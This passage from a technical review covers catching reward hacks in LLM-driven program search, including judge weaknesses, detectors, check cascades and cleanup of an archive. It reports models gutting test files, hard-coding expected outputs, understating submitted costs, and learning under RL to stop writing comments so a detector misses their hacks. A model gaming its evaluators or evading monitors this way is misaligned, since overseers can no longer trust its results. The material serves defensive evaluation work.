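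Deshpande and colleagues examined 34 conversations for each judge to see how it reasoned. Judges often accepted a hack because the user had approved the result. They were also too trusting when the agent admitted taking an inefficient or excessive step. Even when they had honest examples for comparison, they tended to dismiss hacks that degraded the code as ordinary poor engineering, and a more explicit prompt didn't change this. They were more accurate when they quoted specific code and worked out its consequences, for example that a test would always pass because it compared identical values.

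Program search usually has no user in the conversation who could mislead the judge, but a candidate's comments might mislead it by describing a shortcut as a sensible optimization. Removing comments before judging would prevent this, but it would also remove useful evidence, since most of the read-only hacks in HackTrace had a comment identifying the hack. A cautious evaluator could have the judge read the code both with and without comments.

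The improvement from comparing conversations should carry over well to program search, because a search produces many candidates for the same task. The judges in TRACE did best when 90% of a group was honest and worst when only 25% was. Once a hack has spread through a population, most of a candidate's relatives may share it, and the comparison will be less useful. The evaluator can avoid this by including in the comparison some early candidates that a person has checked.

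### When the model adapts to the detector

The results so far come from models that were not rewarded for avoiding a detector. Jiang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on problems with read-only tests, with a penalty based on a detector's score. Each attempt earned one point for passing the visible tests and lost ten times the detector's score, which ranged from 0 to 1. Without a penalty, 82% to 91% of passing solutions were cheats.

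One detector used TF-IDF, a measure of word frequency that gives more weight to words that appear in few documents. Its AUC on the model's own passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14 by step 240. An AUC below 0.5 means the detector usually rated honest solutions as more suspicious than hacks. The model had largely stopped writing comments in its hacks, and the detector gave 339 of the 344 hacks found in the second half of training a score below 0.5. Hacks made up 46% of passing solutions in that period. They came mostly from a few training runs, so the AUC is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.78.

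The 22-feature detector had an AUC of 0.98 over the same steps, and only 1.2% of passing solutions to new problems were cheats. A model can delete a comment without affecting whether its program passes, but a program that stores the expected outputs has to contain them in some form. The model might eventually have learned to disguise the stored values, so results from 240 steps can't show that the detector is safe in a longer search.

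It is also unclear how much the full set of features mattered. The tests were read-only, so the 15 syntax-tree features never varied and only the other seven could distinguish one solution from another. Yet when the team trained a detector on those seven alone, 10.5% of passing solutions cheated over the first 120 steps (95% interval 2.3% to 24.7%), compared with 2.5% for the full detector (1.5% to 3.5%). The intervals overlap, so much of this difference may be chance variation between training runs.

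### Requiring any flag or every flag

An evaluator that uses several checks can reject a candidate if any check flags it, or only if all of them do. Suppose check A finds 75% of hacks, check B finds 80%, and each flags 1% of honest candidates. If their errors are independent, they both miss 25% × 20% = 5% of hacks. The next table assumes that one candidate in 100 is a hack.

| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
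|---|---|---|---|
| Reject if either check flags | 95% | 1.99% | 33% |
| Reject only if both flag | 60% | 0.01% | 98% |

Rejecting a candidate when any check flags it suits a search where one missed hack could take over and new candidates are easy to generate. If each rejection has serious consequences, such as disqualifying a competition entry, it is more suitable to reject only when every check flags the candidate.

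Assuming that the two checks err independently is optimistic. If check A misses every hack that B misses, the two together still catch only 80% of hacks, the same as B alone. If both checks also flag the same honest candidates, requiring two flags gives a precision of 43% instead of 98%.

LLM judges seem especially likely to make the same errors. The three best models in TRACE agreed on 90.9% of verdicts, while repeated runs of the same model agreed on 90.1%, so a judge from another company added hardly more variety than running the first judge again. These judges missed many hacks, so their agreement can't come from accuracy alone, and they must have missed some of the same hacks. It is better to combine checks that use different evidence, such as a judge that reads the code and a hidden test that examines only the output.

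Jiang and colleagues improved on yes-or-no votes by adding up scores. Their main detector uses Qwen3-8B's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it writes. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the two best activation detectors found 92% and 93% of hacks. Putting the scores of three activation detectors and the 22-feature detector on a common scale and adding them with equal weights raised this to 99.3% at the same false-positive rate. Adding scores helps because a hack with a borderline score on one detector may score high on another, and a yes-or-no vote discards how high each score was. Users of a closed model can't see its activations, but they could add the scores of other checks.

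### Estimating how many hacks escaped

If checks catch 50 hacks in a search, the search may have contained 50 or 500. SOL-ExecBench rejected 14.5% of submissions, and reviewers found four hacks in KernelBench-Verified, but neither figure measures how many hacks went undetected.

Capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, can give a rough estimate of how many hacks two checks both missed. Suppose check A finds 40 real hacks, check B finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. B found half of the hacks that A found. If the checks are independent, B should also have found about half of all the hacks, so the total is about 60. Together the checks found 50 different hacks, so both missed about ten.

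This estimate is too low if the two checks tend to miss the same hacks. If the two lists shared 28 hacks instead of 20, the estimated total would be 43 and the checks would have found 42, so they would seem to have missed only one. But the overlap might be large only because both checks find the same obvious hacks, and both could still miss any number of subtle ones.

It is safer to examine a random sample of the candidates that passed. HackTrace, for example, at first had GPT-5.4 judge only attempts that had passed the visible tests or changed them, and filtered out very short solutions. It then had GPT-5.4 judge 1,000 random editable-test attempts that had been skipped, and 104 were hacks. Of these, 99 had emptied or gutted the test file and contained no solution, so the length filter had removed them. Judging more attempts eventually added 8,413 hacks, about a quarter of the final total.

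If a random sample of *n* candidates contains no hacks, the true share is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. If someone reads 300 randomly sampled candidates and finds no hacks, the limit is about 1%, provided the reader would recognize a hack. A set of 10,000 accepted candidates could then still contain about 100 hacks.

### From coding agents to program search

Average recall understates the danger in program search, where a single missed hack can take over the search. If ten unrelated hacks appear and a check catches each with 74.6% probability, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.746¹⁰, or about 95%. With the combined detector's recall of 99.3%, that chance is 7% for ten hacks and 50% for 100. This calculation doesn't apply to related hacks, because a check that misses a hack will probably also miss its descendants, while catching the original may prevent the descendants.

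A search also needs to separate hacks from honest candidates that score well, which can be harder than separating them from failed candidates. When only HackTrace attempts that passed the visible tests were compared, the AUC with editable tests fell from 0.988 to 0.892 for the 15-feature detector and from 0.991 to 0.969 for the 22-feature detector. These values are uncertain because only 17 problems had both honest and cheating attempts that passed.

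The hacks also differ. A classifier that recognizes edited tests adds little when the evaluator restores protected code from a clean copy. Features that check the source code for expected outputs require a list of those outputs, which the tour problem doesn't have. HackTrace's categories don't cover work hidden from a GPU timer or a legitimate-looking program that exploits an error in the scoring rule.

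Detectors may not recognize hacks that were absent from their training data. When Jiang and colleagues trained activation detectors only on attempts with editable tests, the detectors' AUC on attempts with read-only tests ranged from 0.59 to 0.96, depending on the design. Training on both types raised the AUC of every design to at least 0.995. A detector that works well on programming contests therefore needs a separate test on known GPU hacks before anyone relies on it to screen kernels.

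An LLM judge's accuracy depends on the size of the candidate program. *EvilGenie* notes that earlier researchers found judges much less accurate on large software projects than on contest problems. An evolved block with one short function is closer to a contest problem, but searches like SATLUTION rewrite whole repositories, which are probably closer to large software projects.

Of these studies, HackTrace's penalty experiment most closely resembles a running search. Most program searches don't retrain the model, but selection creates similar pressure. Hacks that a check catches leave no descendants, while those it misses can become parents and appear in later prompts. The remaining hacks will therefore tend to be ones the check can't recognize, and its recall may be much lower late in a search than in a test on early candidates.

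## Using the checks inside a running search

An evaluator needs several checks because no single one is likely to stay accurate through a long search. Running all of them on every candidate would usually take too long, so the evaluator can use a cascade, in which a candidate must pass the fast checks before it reaches the slow ones.

### The order of the checks

A sensible order for most searches is:

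1. Parse the candidate and screen its syntax tree.
2. Compare its protected code with the trusted copy.
3. Run it on a few small inputs.
4. Repeat that run in a fresh process and compare the outputs.
5. Run it on the full inputs, measure the running time and calculate the score.
6. Score the best candidates on hidden inputs.
7. Send the few that remain to an LLM judge or a person.

The best order for the checks depends on how long each one takes and what share of candidates it rejects. Suppose two independent checks take *a* and *b* seconds and reject shares *r* and *s* of the candidates. Starting with the check that takes *a* seconds requires *a* + (1 − *r*)*b* seconds per candidate on average, and the reverse order requires *b* + (1 − *s*)*a*. The first order is faster when *a*/*r* is less than *b*/*s*, so the check that takes the least time per rejection should run first. For example,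 a five-second run that rejects half of the candidates takes 10 seconds per rejection, so it should come before a two-second check that rejects 5% and takes 40 seconds per rejection.

The static checks should come first even if they reject very little, because they keep dangerous code from running. Where to place the LLM judge depends on how long a candidate takes to run. In the training described in *Frontis-MA1*, the judge reads each program before execution, and programs flagged as hacks never reach the sandbox. This makes sense for machine-learning tasks, where running a program can take much longer than reading it.

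### A cost estimate for 1,000 candidates

Google Cloud's *Experimentation best practices* recommends starting with about 100 programs and using thousands for hard problems, so 1,000 is a realistic number. The costs and pass rates in this table are illustrative.

| Stage | Candidates | Cost each | Total cost | Candidates that continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parse and screen | 1,000 | 0.02 s | 20 s | 80% |
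| Compare protected code | 800 | 0.01 s | 8 s | 95% |
| Run on small inputs | 760 | 5 s | 63 min | 50% |
| Repeat the run | 380 | 5 s | 32 min | 95% |
| Full timed run | 361 | 60 s | 6.0 h | Best 40 |
| Hidden inputs | 40 | 120 s | 1.3 h | 50% |
| LLM judge | 20 | $0.10 | $2 | Best 5 |
| Human review | 5 | 15 min | 1.25 h | |

The machine time is about 9 hours. Running all six automatic stages on every candidate would take 53 hours, and judging every candidate would cost $100. A person would need 250 hours to read all 1,000 candidates.

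The full timed run accounts for two-thirds of the machine time, while the static checks take 28 seconds in total, so speeding up the static checks would save almost no machine time. Google Cloud advises keeping each evaluation to about ten minutes or less, and using a cascade when the full evaluation takes a lot of compute.

The last three stages should run as soon as a candidate reaches the top of the rankings. If they run only after the search ends, a hack may already have hundreds of descendants. The cascade also rejects some legitimate programs. If each of seven checks independently rejects 1% of them, about 7% will fail at least one.

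*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* describes a two-stage cascade in which the first stage took 60 to 90 seconds, the second took 300 to 450 seconds, and only about 12% of programs passed the first. At the midpoints of those ranges, the cascade would take about 33 hours to process 1,000 candidates. Running the second stage alone on all of them would take 104 hours.

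### A pattern search followed by a judge

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) combined a low-compute search for suspicious patterns with an LLM judge to find cheating in ProgramBench. In this benchmark, an agent receives a program it can run but not read, and must write new source code that behaves the same way. The rules forbid copying the original, using the internet, and submitting a program that wraps the original or derives from it.

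The first stage uses regular expressions (text-matching patterns) and other mechanical checks. It searches the submitted files for the original project's copyright notice, its exact file names, precompiled programs and signs that the submission calls the original program. It also collects commands that could have reached the internet and remarks by the agent that might refer to cheating. Salle and colleagues designed these patterns to catch as many hacks as possible and expected most matches to be false alarms.

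In the second stage, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 reads the task's rules, a list of the submitted files and the matches from the first stage. It then outputs "yes", "no" or "uncertain" for whether the agent attempted to cheat. The default is "no", and a "yes" requires a specific file, command or quotation as evidence. The verdict doesn't cover whether the attempt raised the score.

The judge reviews every run, including those that match no patterns. The patterns select the evidence it sees, which saves a lot of reading because a single run can have more than 1,000 steps. However, the judge sees only file names and selected passages, so it has little chance of noticing a hack that matches none of the patterns.

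The review found 96 runs that broke the rules. The judge had to quote its evidence, so Salle and colleagues could search the logs for the moment when each violation began. They found that moment in 80 of the 96 runs. They didn't report a human check of these verdicts, only of a different judge that assessed whether the agents' summaries still mentioned the rules.

A program search could use the same design by broadening the syntax-tree screen and sending its findings to a judge. A small set of unambiguous rules could still reject candidates immediately.

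### What to return when a check fails

The evaluator must return a value for a failed candidate, and that value affects what the search does next. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* and its related guides describe three options.

| Return value | Google Cloud's example | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| `None` | A forbidden operation in the syntax tree | A suspected hack |
| A large negative number, such as −10,000 | Code that fails validation before it runs | Code that can't run, or a hack if the software doesn't accept `None` |
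| Partial credit | 0.8 for passing four of five tests | An honest bug |

Returning `None` makes AlphaEvolve ignore the program. This is appropriate for a hack, since improving it would not help the search, but it is a poor response to an ordinary bug, because a program that passes four of five tests may need only a small correction. *Let the Barbarians In* also recommends scores that rise smoothly as programs improve.

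Partial credit for a hack would be harmful. If each forbidden operation lowered the score only slightly, a candidate with one would outscore a candidate with three. The search would then favor programs in which the screen detected fewer forbidden operations, including those that hid the same hack better.

The search should replace a hacking candidate's score with a large negative number, not subtract a penalty from it. Google Cloud suggests applying penalties to the score to discourage reward hacking, but if a hack has a false score of 10 billion, subtracting 10,000 hardly changes it.

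When a search has several metrics, AlphaEvolve can keep the best program for each one, so a hack with a terrible overall score might survive because it has the best score on another metric. If validation fails, the evaluator should return a value below the legitimate range for every metric, or return `None`. Google Cloud recommends returning zero for the performance metrics, but zero can be too high. AlphaEvolve maximizes every metric, so users have to report a delay of 120 milliseconds as −120, and zero would beat any legitimate result.

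In other systems, a negative reward may not keep a program out of later rounds. The search in *Frontis-MA1* has a debugging step that chooses programs with zero or negative rewards. If a search like this stored a detected hack with a negative reward, it could give the hack back to the model to repair.

The evaluator can't always distinguish a hack from a bug, so the simplest approach is to base the response on which check failed. A wrong answer on an ordinary test gets partial credit, while a change to protected code returns `None`. If repeated runs give different outputs, the program may be guessing or may have a bug, so the evaluator can withhold the score but send the model a message that its outputs must be repeatable.

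### Failure messages can teach the model the check

Telling the model which test failed and what the error was helps it fix an ordinary bug, but the same detail about a hack can help it avoid detection next time. For example, if a message gives the shortest plausible running time, the model can write a slower program that still skips the required computation.

Google Cloud's guides disagree about whether AlphaEvolve uses these messages. The guide to implementing evaluators says failure logs are useful for later analysis but not as a search signal. The guide to the evaluator's architecture says the system passes failure details into future prompts so the model can learn from them. The safest assumption is that the model can see anything the evaluator returns.

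Other frameworks show diagnostics to the model by design. In GEPA, an evaluator can return diagnostic information with a score, and a language model uses that information to plan the next change. GEPA can also capture printed output for this purpose, so a check that prints the reasons for its result might accidentally reveal them to the model.

The prompt can state simple rules, such as a ban on certain modules, because legitimate candidates need to follow them. When a hidden test, timing check or LLM judge rejects a candidate, the model should receive only a general rejection, and the full explanation can go into a private log.

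### The Vesper experiment

In May 2026, Ishibashi and colleagues tested an LLM judge inside a program search. Their system, Vesper, uses coding agents that can read files, run programs and fix their own errors. After the evaluator scores a candidate, a separate agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Vesper doesn't let flagged candidates become parents.

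Ishibashi and colleagues compared two OpenAI models, gpt-5.2-codex and the cheaper gpt-5.1-codex-mini, on the 26-circle packing problem, with and without hack detection. They also varied whether agents could search a database of earlier attempts. Each condition had two runs, each with a budget of 40 million tokens. The cheaper model was the judge in every condition that used one.

| Model | Detection | Database access | Candidates per run | Flagged as hacks | Best raw score | Best score after exclusions |
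|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex | Yes | Yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63110 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | Yes | No | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | No | Yes | 742 | Not measured | Over 10¹⁰ | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | No | No | 452 | Not measured | Over 10¹⁰ | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | Yes | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.61232 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | No | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.62721 |
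| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | No | Yes | 90 | Not measured | 2.63598 | 2.63598 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | No | No | 110 | Not measured | 2.63586 | 2.63586 |

The candidate counts and hack rates are averages over the two runs, while each score is the higher of the two runs' scores. For one condition, the table lists 26 hacks among 338 candidates, but the paper's text lists 29 among 352, or 8.2%. The larger figures may come from one of the two runs.

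Once obvious hacks are excluded, gpt-5.2-codex did not find better packings with detection than without it, contrary to what Ishibashi and colleagues claim. For the runs without detection, they removed every score above 3, which no valid packing can reach. The best remaining score was 2.63599 both with and without database access. With detection, the best score was 2.63599 in one of these settings and 2.63110 in the other.

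The judge prevented an absurd score from becoming the official winner, but a one-line limit on the score did that too, at almost no cost. The judge could still help by catching hacks that score below 3, which the limit misses. The experiment can't show how often it did, because the researchers didn't report a human review of the flagged programs or of those that passed.

Detection also used part of the budget. With gpt-5.2-codex, it added about 16,000 to 29,000 tokens per candidate, so the search produced about a quarter fewer candidates. Judging only the candidates near the top of the rankings would avoid most of this extra token use.

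The experiment was a weak test of whether detection improves a search. Several conditions reached almost the same score as the best known packings, which left little room for improvement, and two runs are too few to measure small differences. The searches without detection still found excellent packings despite the hacks, so one false score doesn't always ruin a search, at least when the system also chooses some parents from lower in the rankings, as Vesper does.

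The difference between the models is clearer. The judge flagged none of the roughly 376 candidates from gpt-5.1-codex-mini, whereas a rate of 7.8% would have produced about 29. That model's raw scores also stayed within the possible range when detection was off. These results support the claim that gpt-5.2-codex cheated more, but two models are too few to show that hacking rises in proportion to capability. The higher hack rate with database access could be chance, since there were so few runs.

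### How selection favors what a check misses

Selection alone can weaken a check during a search, much as training against a detector's score can. Suppose a check catches 90% of one type of hack and 10% of another, and the two types are equally common, so it catches 50% of hacks overall. After one round of screening, the type it usually misses makes up 90% of the surviving hacks. If each survivor leaves the same number of descendants with the same hack, the check will catch only 18% of hacks in the next round and 11% in the round after that.

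The same effect weakens LLM judges. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how Samvelyan and colleagues used an evolutionary search to find prompts that made a language model give unsafe answers. A second model scored the answers. The search found and favored prompts that made the second model label safe answers as unsafe. The researchers switched to a judge that compared answers, which proved more resistant.

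Google Cloud's guide to choosing a score similarly warns against using an LLM's rating as the live score because the search can quickly exploit it. An LLM judge is safer as an occasional check on the winning programs.

In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured how far one missed hack can spread. They examined 600 runs of 200 rounds each, across five tasks. One task was to schedule 300 database transactions efficiently, and the evaluator accepted a program that scheduled only three. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used this exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the same score.

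The exploit produced the best program in only three of 120 runs on that task, but it made one search method appear 5.06 times as good as independent sampling, in which the model writes every program from scratch. After Oved and colleagues required programs to schedule all 300 transactions, the ratio fell to 1.02. The false advantage was so large because they compared the best program from 40 runs. If 2.5% of runs end with a hack, the chance that at least one of 40 does is about 64%.

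Limiting what the model can edit leaves fewer hacks for selection to act on. *Let the Barbarians In* found that reward hacks were more frequent and subtler when the model could rewrite a whole file than when it could only make targeted edits.

### Keeping one check until the end

As with hidden inputs, at least one strong check should stay out of the loop until the user has chosen a winner.

In *Harmony Harness*, one evolved program got a perfect score on all 30 security tasks used in the search, where the original program had scored 46.7. The improvement was an artifact, because the search decided which changes to accept using the same tasks it was trying to improve on.

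With waiting, a hack may waste the whole run. The longest search in the KV cache project took about three weeks. For a search of that length, the user could run the withheld check on the current winner every few days and stop the search if the winner fails. The result should not go to the model or change any scores. If the user resumes the search after a failure, the final winner needs a new check.

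### Auditing new records

A sudden jump in the score is a good reason to pause and inspect a candidate before the search builds new programs from it. A score very close to a known limit is also suspicious, which is how the KV cache team found the two programs that skipped compression.

A threshold for large jumps misses hacks that raise the score a little at a time. Oved and colleagues used a more thorough method, going through each run in order and rerunning a candidate only if its score would beat the best valid score so far. This took about six reruns per run instead of 200.

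Six records is about what chance would produce. In a random sequence of *n* different scores, the average number of records is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*, because the score in position *k* has a 1/*k* chance of being the highest so far. This comes to 5.9 for 200 candidates and 7.5 for 1,000. Real searches usually produce more records because their scores tend to rise, but checking every record still takes little work.

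The audit must independently check any program-submitted data that the evaluator trusts. Another task asked programs to plan data transfers across a network at low cost. The evaluator calculated the cost from network data that the program submitted, so a program could understate its prices. Rerunning the program gave the same false cost. Oved and colleagues found the problem only by comparing the submitted data with the real network. They also recommend recording a basic measure of completeness for every candidate, such as the number of transactions scheduled. This record would have made most of their reruns unnecessary.

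### Removing a hack's descendants

When a check exposes a hack already in the program database, removing that one program leaves its descendants and any copies on other islands in place. Vesper, for example, sends the top 10% of each island's programs to neighboring islands after every 50 candidates.

A hack can also spread between programs that have no parent link. In the OpenEvolve runs that Ishibashi and colleagues used for comparison, each prompt included three high-scoring programs and two others chosen for variety. The model could copy a hack from any of them. The database should therefore record every program that appeared in each prompt.

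```
clean_up(hack):
    remove hack and its copies on every island
    lineage = every program descended from them
    exposed = every other program whose prompt
              included the hack or a member of its lineage

    for each program in lineage or exposed:
        if a reliable check for this hack exists:
            run it, and remove the program if it fails
        else if the program is in lineage:
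            remove it
        else:
            send it for review
```

A reliable check, such as counting the scheduled transactions, can show that a descendant of a cheating program no longer cheats. An LLM judge's approval is not enough to keep a descendant, because a judge that caught the hack in one program may miss it in the next. Removing some honest programs is usually a small loss, since the search can generate more.

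If agents can read notes on earlier attempts, the cleanup should also remove any notes that describe the hack. Sometimes almost nothing will be left. Oved and colleagues dropped three runs from their comparison because the exploit had filled the entire upper part of the archive. Regular backups of the database let the user return to a point before the hack appeared.

### Rescoring the archive after a repair

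Repairing the evaluator changes how it scores new candidates, but the database still contains the old scores. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens if a search keeps using them. Language models edited programs that decide whether a request has permission to proceed. Some edits saved time by storing earlier decisions, which was safe under the original rules. The researchers then changed the rules so that another part of the system could withdraw permission without notifying the program, and added tests for this.

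The researchers continued 48 searches under the new rules, using selection methods from OpenEvolve and another system. When the archives kept their old scores, 22 searches ended with an unsafe program, even though every affected archive contained a correct one. When they rescored the archives first, no search ended with a program that failed the new safety tests. A separate set of tests found three unsafe programs among the rescored searches and 25 among the others, so rescoring helped but did not catch unsafe programs that the new safety tests missed.

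In a related experiment with 72 searches, rechecking only the programs chosen for further editing left 22 unsafe winners. Rechecking the final choice removed them all. The unsafe winners were not reward hacks, but a hack with an old high score would keep its place in the same way. A program search should therefore use the rechecked scores to choose both the programs to edit further and the winner.

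An evaluator may need more than one repair. In *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on circle packing with an evaluator from which they had deliberately omitted checks for overlaps and boundaries. The model soon got a false score of 35.46. The first repair added the missing checks but allowed overlaps of up to 10⁻⁸, while the task allowed only 10⁻¹². Later candidates exploited the difference, which led to a second repair. The search then reached a valid score of 2.635983.

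The model wrote these repairs itself, but it couldn't change a trusted evaluator that the system consulted between training phases. Whenever the two evaluators disagreed about a candidate, the system stored that candidate as a test case. It accepted a repair only if the repair fixed more of the stored cases without breaking others. Users who repair an evaluator by hand can do the same by keeping every known hack as a test case, and some good programs that the evaluator should still accept.

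Rescoring corrects the rankings, but it can't recover the search effort that went into a hack. After the KV cache team repaired its evaluator, both former winners scored well below 84.5, the score of the team's best method. Zeng, Lan and colleagues therefore reran their searches with repaired evaluators instead of relying only on rescored results.

Zhang and colleagues found that models recovered more often when they edited the original correct program than when they edited the failed one, although the advantage varied between models. Restarting from the seed program or the last clean copy is therefore worth doing after a hack has taken over, instead of asking the model to repair the hack.
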